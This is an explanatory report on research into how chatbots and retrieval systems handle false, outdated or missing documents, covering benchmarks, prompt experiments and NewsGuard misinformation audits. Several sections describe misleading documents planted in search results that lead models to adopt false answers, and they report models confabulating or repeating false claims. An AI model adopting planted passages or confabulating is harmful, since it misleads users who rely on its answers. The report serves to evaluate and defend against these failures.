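Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the answers, and no person checked its verdicts. GPT-5.1, used as a second judge, agreed with it on 92% of 200 sampled responses. The disagreements are too few to explain a gap of nearly 50 points between GPT-5.1's results on old and new events. All six models are now out of date, as the newest, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025.

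### Asking the model to check

One safeguard is to have the model check the passage before answering. FutureBench's Verify prompt told the model to consider whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent, and to abstain if it wasn't. But the prompt also made the passage the "primary basis" for the decision, whereas the Baseline prompt let the model's own belief take precedence.

On events before the training cutoff, Verify made all five tested models perform worse. The share of false answers that o4-mini adopted rose from 34% to 87%. Accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92% to 63% for GPT-5.1, mostly because it abstained.

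One question asked which caucus the US politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under Baseline, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" with both the true and the false passage. Under Verify, it abstained when given the true passage and repeated the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when given the false one. It made both errors on 195 of the 877 questions it had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline.

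Lai and Huang separated the effect of the check from that of the priority rule on the 902 most recent questions. When the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check, all five models in the comparison adopted about 97% of the false answers. The Verify prompt, which included the check, lowered this by 2 to 18 points. The check therefore probably helped a little, and the instruction to rely on the passage probably led the models to adopt the false answers. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the check may not explain the whole drop.

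The Adversarial-Aware prompt instead warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. This worked well on events covered by the models' training. GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had replaced with planted ones under Verify, and accuracy with true passages hardly changed. The prompt helped less on the 902 post-cutoff questions, where o4-mini had much less relevant knowledge. There, o4-mini's adoption of planted answers fell only from 82% under Baseline to 75%.

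This prompt could be a bad choice for a news chatbot. A model that learned in 2024 that Francis was pope might reject a correct article about Leo XIV. FutureBench's results don't rule this out, because it mostly asks about particular events, and on its newer questions a model is more likely to have no answer than an outdated one.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues had models state the passage's answer and their own, and identify where the two conflicted, before choosing. On passages with a swapped name, accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 79.3% when the prompt only warned about conflicts. Recording both answers also lets a tester see which source the model followed, which can't be seen from the final score alone. The method can't help much when the model has no answer of its own.

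### How many passages must be false for the check to pay

On post-cutoff events, Verify did reduce false-answer adoption for three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 10.7 points, from 71.6% to 60.9%. Of the 247 answers that stopped following the false passage, 243 became abstentions and only 4 became correct. Meanwhile, Claude's accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, again mostly through abstention. (It is a coincidence that both figures start at 71.6.)

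Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the passages are false and how much a wrong answer costs. Let *f* be the share of passages that are false and *L* the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the earlier scoring rule. If both changes are treated as moves to abstention, then for every 100 questions Verify saves 10.7 × *f* × *L* points and loses 15.6 × (1 − *f*). The two are equal when

*f* = 15.6 / (15.6 + 10.7*L*).

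With a penalty of one point, Verify pays only if more than about 59% of the passages are false. With a penalty of three, the figure is about 33%. The same calculation works for the other two models, since nearly all their abandoned false answers also became abstentions:

| Model | Fall in false-answer adoption | Fall in accuracy with true passages | Break-even, penalty 1 | Break-even, penalty 3 |
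|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 points | 15.6 points | 59% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.0 points | 19.5 points | 62% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.4 points | 19.3 points | 81% | 59% |

The Verify prompt had no clear effect on adoption for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but it lowered their accuracy. For o4-mini, it made both adoption and accuracy worse, so it would not be worthwhile whatever the share of false passages.

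In all three rows of the table, the model lost more correct answers than it avoided false ones. Verify seems to have made these models warier of every passage without helping them tell which ones were false. They had little basis for judging, since they didn't know the events and the passages named no source. A search engine that returned false reports a third of the time on ordinary news would be very bad, so a developer would usually do better without this prompt. The calculation leaves out passages that lack the answer, where abstaining is right, but Claude already abstained on 81% of those under Baseline.

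### When the correct document is there too

Real searches usually return several documents, and a correct one may contradict a false one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such conflicts, using 959 multiple-choice questions and six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each question comes with a correct passage and two misleading ones that point to the same wrong answer.

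One question might be what California's minimum wage was at the start of 2015. A true but misplaced passage gives the figure for 2016, while a false one presents that figure as the one for 2015. Other questions change the place or person instead of the year.

The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage. The misplaced passage alone led models to the wrong answer 29% of the time, and the false one 75% of the time. Adding the correct passage cut these figures to 1% and 21%. The false passage misled models 38% of the time when it came before the correct one, but only 4% when it came after. The order of search results could therefore determine a model's answer even when the right page is among them.

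Wang and colleagues also told models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. This roughly halved the errors from misplaced passages, mainly because the models abstained instead of answering. The models also gave fewer correct answers, even when the correct passage was present. Verify had much the same drawback.

Models newer than any in FutureBench have done badly in a harder version of the task. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which search repeatedly and assemble an answer from what they find. Adding one misleading document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 26% and DeepSeek V4 Flash to 1%. OpenAI and Google have since released later models.

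In all 100 tasks for which the researchers logged GPT-5.4's searches, it retrieved both the true evidence and the false document, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it found the right documents. GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It may have stopped searching once it found a page that stated an answer outright, since the true answer had to be worked out from original records. That would help explain why the false document did so much more harm than in MisleadQA, where a single passage gives the correct answer.

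FutureBench's passages name no source, though a source's apparent authority can affect whether a model adopts a false claim. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini Deep Research misleading documents while leaving its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion 54% of the time when the documents appeared to come from high-authority sources, and 8% when they appeared to come from low-authority ones. Adoption also rose with the number of documents, from 27% for one to 54% for three. FutureBench's adoption rates may therefore be too high for claims on obviously poor websites, but they are probably a better guide to what happens when a respected outlet makes a mistake.

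### Documents that used to be right

In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had led courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades. A 2020 article explaining *Chevron* was accurate when it was published, but a chatbot that relies on it today will describe the law wrongly.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Of the questions a model answered correctly without any document, they counted how many it got wrong after reading an outdated one.

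On the medical questions, an outdated document shown with its year and no further instruction overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Up-to-date documents didn't turn any correct answer into a wrong one, even with that instruction, which shows that the outdated content caused the errors, rather than the mere presence of a document.

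Ahmed and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which is much stronger. On its own it answered 92–100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It overturned a much smaller share in the other fields (12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy), though the samples were small.

The prompt in the GPT-5.5 test seems to have included the instruction to follow the document. If so, the medical result reflects instruction-following as much as poor judgement, because a model that kept its own answer would have violated the prompt. The 30% and 37% figures are a fairer guide to how a chatbot behaves without such an instruction, but they come from two small models released in 2024. The same test on a current model, with a neutral prompt, would be more informative than either set of results.

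To test whether models notice a document's age, the researchers used 50 reversals in advice. For each one, they showed models the same old document with two different dates for "today", one before the advice changed and one after. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 7. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47.

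The larger models could evidently use an expiry date once they had one. Their failure with publication dates alone is understandable, because a publication date doesn't show whether anyone later withdrew the advice, and plenty of guidance from 2018 still holds. A search system would help more by finding the withdrawal notice than by displaying the year.

Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine when the dates were accurate, but 53–61% were still overturned. With wrong dates, the ranking never put the up-to-date document first. Wrong dates are a realistic problem because web pages often show a new date after a trivial edit.

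### Facts that keep changing

Some facts change every few months rather than reversing once. The title of the world's richest person, for example, changed hands six times between January 2024 and September 2025. To say who held it on a given day, a model has to pick the right name from several that were all correct at some point.

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a collection of 513 dated facts of this kind from Wikipedia, covering January 2024 to October 2025. They wrote questions that need one fact ("Who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?"), several dates for one subject, or facts about several subjects. They also asked 111 questions about events before 2024. GPT-4o scored as follows, in percent:

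| Method | One fact | Several dates | Several subjects | Before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 14.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 61.3 |
| One search | 86.7 | 50.5 | 25.4 | 9.9 |
| Repeated searches | 93.4 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 7.2 |
| Chronos | 96.3 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 64.0 |

Chronos is the researchers' own method. It works like this:

1. The model extracts the names in the question and the period it asks about.
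2. The software scores each stored fact, giving 75% of the weight to how well its meaning matches and 25% to how close its date is to that period. The date score is 1 inside the period and falls to about 0.37 for a fact 180 days outside it.
3. It arranges the best matches on a timeline, and the model adds relevant older events from memory.
4. The model adds facts that seem to be missing, or requests another search for them. The software then links the events that involve the same person or organisation.
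5. The model answers from the full timeline and from a separate history of each name.

One question asked which company's rising share price made Elon Musk lose the title of world's richest person on 10 September 2025. The stored facts included that Larry Ellison took the title that day and that Oracle's shares had surged, but not that Ellison co-founded Oracle. The model supplied that fact itself.

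The gain on questions about several subjects is large, even though there were only 59 of them. Ordinary search's drop from 61% to 10% on older questions is much less meaningful, because the collection contained nothing from before 2024 and the prompt for the single-search method let the model use "ONLY" the retrieved facts. The model had no permitted way to answer those questions, and the scoring gave no credit for abstaining. Chronos avoided the problem by asking the model what it remembered. Without that step, Chronos's score on the older questions fell from 64% to 6%.

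This is the opposite of the risk in FutureBench. A model can discard correct knowledge if the prompt tells it to trust only the documents, or keep outdated knowledge if the prompt tells it to put memory first. A developer has to test questions where the model's memory is correct and questions where it is outdated before choosing a prompt.

The researchers also tried changing the model instead of giving it documents. Further training on the new facts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 11% to 71% on single-fact questions, but only from 1% to 4% on questions about several dates. Its score on pre-2024 questions fell from 46% to 35%. Methods that edit individual facts inside the model did worse. After one such method, WISE, the model answered "Elon Musk" for five different dates, although he held the title on only two of them.

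All three models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B) are long out of date, because the researchers needed models that had learned nothing after 2023. The stored facts were also short, correct and precisely dated, which makes them far easier to put in order than a page of search results.

### When the answer isn't there

A model given FutureBench's insufficient passages should nearly always abstain when asked about a post-cutoff event. Under Baseline, abstention ranged from 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini therefore answered 73% of these questions, and most of those answers must have been confabulations, because it had got only 5% of the post-cutoff questions right from memory. Claude's caution had a drawback, since it also had the lowest accuracy of the six models when given true passages.

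People ask about news events every day before the facts are out. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025. Models labeled each claim real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. Human reviewers decided which claims the evidence could settle at each point. Using the evidence available three days before the event, they marked 84% of the claims as ambiguous.

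With that early evidence, GPT-5.2 chose the right label 81% of the time, GPT-5.1 68%, and Llama 3.3 70B 24%. Llama repeatedly labeled claims real or fake with little evidence. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, more than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives the three labels equal weight. GPT-5.2 had the highest such score, 64, and the program would have scored about 30.

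GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-5.2, at 81% to 77%, once the evidence from three days after the event was available. A test run only after the facts were settled would have ranked GPT-5.1 higher, even though it was more likely to give a verdict too early.

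## Testing chatbots with web search on the day's news

Unlike a model that researchers supply with passages, a chatbot asked about this morning's news has to find its own evidence, and the right article may be only a few hours old. *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, summarises a test of how well six commercial systems did this over two weeks in February 2026.

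Each day the team collected the top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all, with five options each. The questions asked for details that usually appear only in the original article, such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. One asked what stage the actor James Van Der Beek's bowel cancer had reached when doctors first detected it. (It was stage three.)

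All six systems received the same questions on the same day, and each used its own company's search. The prompt gave the date and asked for sources. The latest stated cutoff among the models was January 2025, so none of them could have learned about the week's events in training. These are the percentages correct:

| System | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
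| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash made about one mistake in every 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in seven. With 2,100 questions, the margin of error for the leaders is about one percentage point either way, so the test can't show whether Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 is more accurate. GPT-5's ten-point deficit is far too large to be due to chance.

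The best scores are well above the low 80s that systems had reached on RealTimeQA by 2024, although the two sets of questions differ. The best scores are also for multiple-choice questions, and people asking a chatbot about the news don't give it a list of answers to choose from.

### What the options add

On 6 April, the team gave the systems that day's 150 questions twice, once with the options and once without. Three LLM judges marked the free answers, accepting paraphrases and close rounding, and they all agreed on 94.7% of them. Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, depending on the judge. The ranges show the lowest and highest of the three judges' scores:

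| System | Without options | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82–86 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 78.7–79.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0–78.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.3–76.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7–66.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3–47.3 | 69.3 |

(Gemini 3 Pro's figures leave out the Hindi and French questions, because some of its results were missing. Its lead is therefore partly due to skipping the hardest language.)

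Random guessing explains only part of the difference. A system that could answer 71% of the questions without seeing the options, and guessed at random among five options on the rest, would score about 77%. To reach 87%, the systems must have picked the right option on about 55% of the questions they couldn't otherwise answer, assuming they still got the others right.

An answer from GPT-5 in the February test shows how multiple-choice options help a model. The question was about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, which the BBC gave as 6,240 per 100,000 people. GPT-5 found the number of licences in 2023 and the population in 2019, calculated a rate of about 6,050, and chose 6,240 as the nearest option. Without the options, it would presumably have answered 6,050. Its arithmetic was also wrong, since the numbers it found give about 6,960, roughly halfway between the correct option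 and a wrong one of 7.7% of adults.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from abstentions rather than wrong answers, because the judges were told to mark replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. The five-option questions gave the systems no way to abstain, so neither score measures how often they make up an answer and how often they admit that a search has failed. Separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions would have made the April check much more useful.

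Suzgun and colleagues' figures show Claude in second place with multiple-choice options and fourth without them, which contradicts their report that the systems ranked in the same order in both formats. The reversal is small, because Claude led Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by only one question when they had options. But it does mean that a multiple-choice test can hide differences between good systems that users would notice.

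### Turning off the search

The team also ran the leading systems on the 350 English questions with web search turned off, and their accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions.

Without search, GPT-5's accuracy fell the least, by 31 points compared with Grok's 46. The difference has more to do with how well each system searched than with how much it already knew. GPT-5 got about 58% right without search and Grok about 51%. Search removed roughly three-quarters of GPT-5's errors and more than nine-tenths of Grok's.

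The scores without search overstate what the models knew about the week's events, partly because a model can guess correctly among five options and partly because some questions weren't really about news. One asked which government department houses India's foreign intelligence agency, and another asked when a district of Ankara was created. A model can learn such facts years before they appear in a news story.

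Other questions were about new events but had predictable answers. One asked why NASA had cut short its first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II Moon mission, and the answer was a hydrogen leak. A model could choose correctly using training data about the hydrogen leaks that delayed Artemis I in 2022, without any news from 2026.

The much lower closed-book scores on LiveNewsBench suggest that these advantages shrink without answer options. The 51–61% is close to the 55% success rate that the April check implies for questions the systems couldn't answer without options. When a search fails, a system may therefore be making the same informed guesses it would make without search.

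### Why the answers were wrong

The systems gave 1,497 wrong answers over the two weeks. Three LLM judges sorted them into eight classes:

| Class | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or not enough |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The system used a related source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | It found the right information but gave a malformed answer |
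| Inference override | 8.2% | It put its own reasoning or beliefs ahead of the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" |

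A question in Hindi asked what percentage of the world's working merchant seafarers are Indian. The BBC Hindi article that the question came from gave 7%, but GPT-5 answered 10%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account by two of the researchers, explains that GPT-5 had used an English-language industry website, which gave the widely repeated figure of 10–12%. GPT-5 reported that source faithfully, so its answer was not a confabulation.

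The 10% answer may not have been wrong, since the question didn't mention the BBC and the two figures may count different groups of seafarers. The judges put it under source divergence because it differed from the gold answer, but the BBC isn't always right. Another question asked about the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek*, and the gold answer, which came from the BBC, was six million. Grok 4 looked up the average for each of the six seasons, found that only two were above six million, and calculated an overall average of 4.95 million. It answered five million and was marked wrong, although that answer was right if the season figures are correct.

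Other errors in the table are harder to defend. After floods in Morocco, BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which may have been an earlier count. Since 50,000 wasn't one of the options, it chose 10,000, even though 70,000 was closer.

It is unknown how many of the errors come from doubtful gold answers, but even if every answer classed as source divergence had been right, average accuracy across the six systems would have been 92.0% instead of 88.1%. Doubtful gold answers matter more when comparing the best systems, which are only a few points apart.

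The small share of reading errors supports Suzgun and colleagues' conclusion that finding evidence is the main weakness. However, the team didn't test this by supplying the right article, as Liu and colleagues did with official pages about public services. The three judges agreed on the class of only 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each judge chose a different class, and the team assigned one by a fixed order of priority. The combined 71.5% for the first two classes is probably a fair guide to the size of the problem, but the smaller figures are rough.

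"Retrieval" here also includes the model's decisions. The model usually writes the search query and chooses which results to trust, so a company could improve its search index and still see many of these errors. Gemini 3 Pro was particularly likely to prioritize its own reasoning, which caused 21% of its errors, compared with 6–10% for the others. One question asked when a town councillor in British Columbia had learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. The correct answer was after 5 pm, but Gemini read that the lockdown had started at 1.20 pm and lasted "more than two hours", and calculated an answer of 3.30 pm.

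Only 1.8% of the errors were classed as confused dates or outdated information, which is surprising because stale answers are a common complaint about chatbots. The researchers think the true share is higher, because errors that come from relying on an older article about the same story are usually classed as source divergence. The Moroccan evacuation figures may be an example.

A citation is a poor sign that an answer is right. GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 84.7% and ranked third. Users can open the cited page to check an answer, but in the seafarers case that would only have confirmed the 10% figure.

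### Why Hindi scores were lower

Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9–91.3% in the other five languages, and every system did worst in Hindi. The gap remains large without GPT-4o mini, by far the weakest system. According to Stanford HAI, the other five systems got about 16% of questions wrong in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages.

The researchers argue that the systems understand Hindi well enough but fail to find the right Hindi articles. The results with search turned off support the claim that they understand Hindi. The models scored close to 60% in Hindi, about the same as in English, which would be unlikely if they had misunderstood the questions. The gap appeared when they could search. For GPT-5, search added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi.

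Relying on English sources can explain individual errors, such as the one about seafarers, but not why accuracy was ten points lower in Hindi than in Russian. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the systems cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site when answering Hindi questions. But it made up only 3.1% of the citations for those questions, and it was also among the three most-cited sites for most of the other languages. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together had more than twice the citation share of the leading Russian outlet, yet accuracy was 89.9%. Source divergence was also slightly more common among the French errors than the Hindi ones.

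The systems may have done worse in Hindi because search engines index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly, or struggle with names that have several spellings. BBC Hindi also ran more stories about local affairs, transport and education, subjects on which the systems did worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same subject narrowed the gap but didn't close it. On education questions, for example, the systems still did worst in Hindi.

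The team sent all its questions from servers in the US, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so someone asking the same question in Delhi might get better results. The Russian and Turkish questions also came from US servers, so location would have to affect Hindi more to explain the gap. That is possible, because India has a large English-language press, which gives search engines many English pages to return for an Indian story.

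Repeating the Hindi questions from an Indian address would show how much location matters. Asking them in English as well would help separate the effect of the language from that of the subject, because a system that still failed would probably have trouble with local Indian news in general.

The choice of system mattered at least as much as the language. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% in Hindi, slightly above GPT-5's 88.6% in English.

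### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they are asking about. Gemini 3 Flash imitated this by changing one detail in each of 100 English questions from four days of the test, and four systems answered the altered questions. Each altered question had a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", which was the only answer marked right.

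One question asked how much of Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53%, but its source was the Center for Progressive Reform.

The researchers also recorded whether each system pointed out or corrected the false detail in its written reasoning. These are the results, in percent:

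| System | Right on ordinary questions | Right on false-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 19 | 36 |

GPT-5 did barely better than the 17% expected from guessing among six options, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. With 100 questions, the margins of error are 8–10 points either way, so GPT-5's weakness is clear, but the nine-point gap between Gemini and Claude could easily be chance.

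Claude detected 78 false premises but chose the right option on only 46 questions, so at least 32 times it detected the problem and still chose a wrong option. Suzgun and colleagues take this to mean that detecting a false premise and recovering the correct answer are separate abilities. But some of these replies may have usefully corrected the user and still been scored as wrong. For example, a system might reply that the 53% came from the Center for Progressive Reform, not the Heritage Foundation, and then select 53%. Reading the 32 or more replies would show how many corrected the user.

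Grok 4 shows the opposite pattern, answering correctly at least 11 times without pointing out any false premise. The team suggests that its search often recovered the correct facts anyway. But the right answer was to abstain, so Grok may instead have searched for a Heritage Foundation estimate, found none, and chosen the option for insufficient information. That is still good behaviour, though it leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

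A chatbot can fail to correct a false premise without saying anything false. One altered question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and included the false premise that he had died at 84. His father, the civil-rights leader, was the one who had died. GPT-5 answered that the son's birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. This was true, but GPT-5 never mentioned that he was alive, so a reader would have come away believing that he had died.

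A more serious problem with using the test to decide which chatbot to trust is that a program could score 100% by always choosing the sixth option. The ordinary questions didn't have that option, so the test couldn't measure how often a system rejects a true premise. ChatGPT and Perplexity made that mistake when they denied the capture of Maduro. Training a system to do well on these 100 questions alone might make it deny surprising news more often. A fairer test would mix true and false premises and offer the same six options for both.

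### How far the scores apply to users

Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest of the six systems, also wrote the questions. The team took steps to limit any advantage this gave it and estimates that the remaining advantage is about one point at most. That could account for its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4, but not its ten-point lead over GPT-5.

Using the BBC as the only source raises scores in some ways and lowers them in others. Search engines index it well and many other outlets repeat its stories, so scores on a small local newspaper's reporting would probably be lower. But the BBC also tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, the two Gemini models in 4–7%, and the other three in almost none. Stanford HAI suggests that Grok's higher rate may come from more aggressive collection of web pages, not better search.

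A system that avoids the BBC is at a disadvantage when the gold answer is a figure that only the BBC gives, but it can usually find the facts elsewhere. Claude scored 90.4% without citing the BBC, and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Grok while citing the BBC about a quarter as often.

The team couldn't get people to answer the questions at the same time as the chatbots, so there is no human score to compare with the 95%. The human score on RealTimeQA isn't a fair substitute, because news quizzes cover more prominent facts. A careful reader with a search engine might well have missed some of the BBC's details too, especially where outlets disagreed.

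The researchers describe the six systems as the ones people use, but accessed them through *APIs*, which let other software use a company's models. The consumer apps add instructions and features. For example, in published instructions, Anthropic tells the model in its Claude app to acknowledge that its knowledge may be out of date, while xAI tells Grok that it has "no strict knowledge cutoff". Differences like these could affect how readily an app searches or abstains.

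In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through the API and the web interface, within seconds of each other. Across nine static benchmarks, every system scored lower through the web interface, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions didn't close the accuracy gap.

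Subtracting 3.4 points from the news scores would be a mistake, because Wang and colleagues turned search off or told Gemini not to use it. They also couldn't confirm that the API and the interface used exactly the same model. Their ranking results are more useful here. The order of the systems often changed between the API and the interface when scores were close, but hardly changed on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. So GPT-5 would probably still trail Gemini 3 Flash on news if both were tested through their apps, but the order of the top three systems could easily change.

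With search turned on, a chatbot's web version and its API can cite very different sources. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 shopping questions to the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini three times each, and each time sent the same question to the matching API a fraction of a second later. On average, only 12.0% of the websites cited by either version of ChatGPT for a question were cited by both. For Gemini the figure was 14.8%.

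Some of that difference is ordinary variation, since one system can cite different pages when asked the same thing twice. Shopping questions also have many reasonable sources, while a question about one day's event may have few. Still, most of the errors in the news test came from finding the wrong page or none, so a change of sources could noticeably raise or lower an app's score. Sending each day's news questions to both the app and the API would show whether the app scores higher or lower.

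The scores are also out of date, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models and the project's web page lists no repeat of the test with them. The closest recent comparison is Braintrust's test in August 2026, in which two newer models scored about 80% on LiveNewsBench using their developers' own search. Those questions weren't multiple choice, so the results are more comparable to the April check than to the 95%. However, the events were at least eight months old, so the results can't show whether chatbots have improved at handling the day's news.

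These tests also check far fewer facts than a typical answer about the news contains, so a chatbot can pick the right figure from a list of five and still get something else wrong when it writes a full paragraph. Journalists judged more than 3,000 complete answers for the EBU study, and 20% contained major factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

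## Auditing chatbots for false stories, refusals and skipped searches

In an *audit*, people question the version of a chatbot that the public uses and judge the whole answer, including its tone, what it leaves out and whether the linked pages support it. A benchmark usually checks one fact. Some auditors ask what ordinary readers ask, and others pose as propagandists seeking help. Most audits are small because someone has to read every answer, and their results depend heavily on the choice of questions and on what counts as a failure. Chatbots that got nearly nine in ten of Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice news questions right can therefore do much worse in an audit without having become less accurate.

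### Ten false claims at a time

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and catalogues false stories, has audited the main chatbots since July 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten false claims that are spreading online, and staff put each claim to every chatbot in three ways. They ask about the claim neutrally (an "innocent" prompt), ask for more details as if it were true (a "leading" prompt), and try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation (a "malign actor" prompt). They record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, gave no real response or repeated it. Repeating the claim with only a general warning to be careful counts as misinformation.

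NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. The company calls this "a structural tradeoff", in which chatbots gained live web search, stopped declining questions and began to rely on unreliable websites.

The trend is less consistent when other rounds are included. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first round, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) gives those for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July. The last column below shows debunks minus false answers, which is the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of one point per false answer.

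| Round | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked it | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 11 |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 30 |

Falsehoods nearly doubled between the two Augusts but fell by a third between the two Julys, although non-responses fell steeply over that year too.

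It is debatable whether the chatbots got worse even between the two Augusts. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a "fail rate" that counts non-responses and falsehoods equally, and this improved from 49% to 35%. Debunks rose by 14 percentage points and falsehoods by 17. With non-responses counted as neutral, the 2025 chatbots are better overall only if the harm of a false answer is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a debunk. Most people would probably consider a false news story more harmful than that.

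NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. That audit added DeepSeek to the ten chatbots from August. NewsGuard audited the same eleven again in May, but its announcement gives no overall rate.

### Whether search caused the rise

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that the chatbots had gained web search and begun answering every prompt. Companies also released new models that year, and NewsGuard tested new claims in each audit. Any of these changes could have raised the rate.

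Falsehoods rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, the last month of the series, while non-responses fell by only 5. Even if every one of those former non-responses became a falsehood, something else must have caused the other 10 points. The August claims may have been harder. Each round has only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated on every prompt would add ten points.

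Results for individual chatbots also fit the search explanation poorly. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity repeated none of the false claims in August 2024 and 46% a year later. Perplexity has searched the web since its launch in 2022, so gaining search can't explain the increase. Claude gained search in March 2025, yet that August it repeated false claims in only 3 of 30 answers (10%), the lowest rate of the ten chatbots in The Decoder's report.

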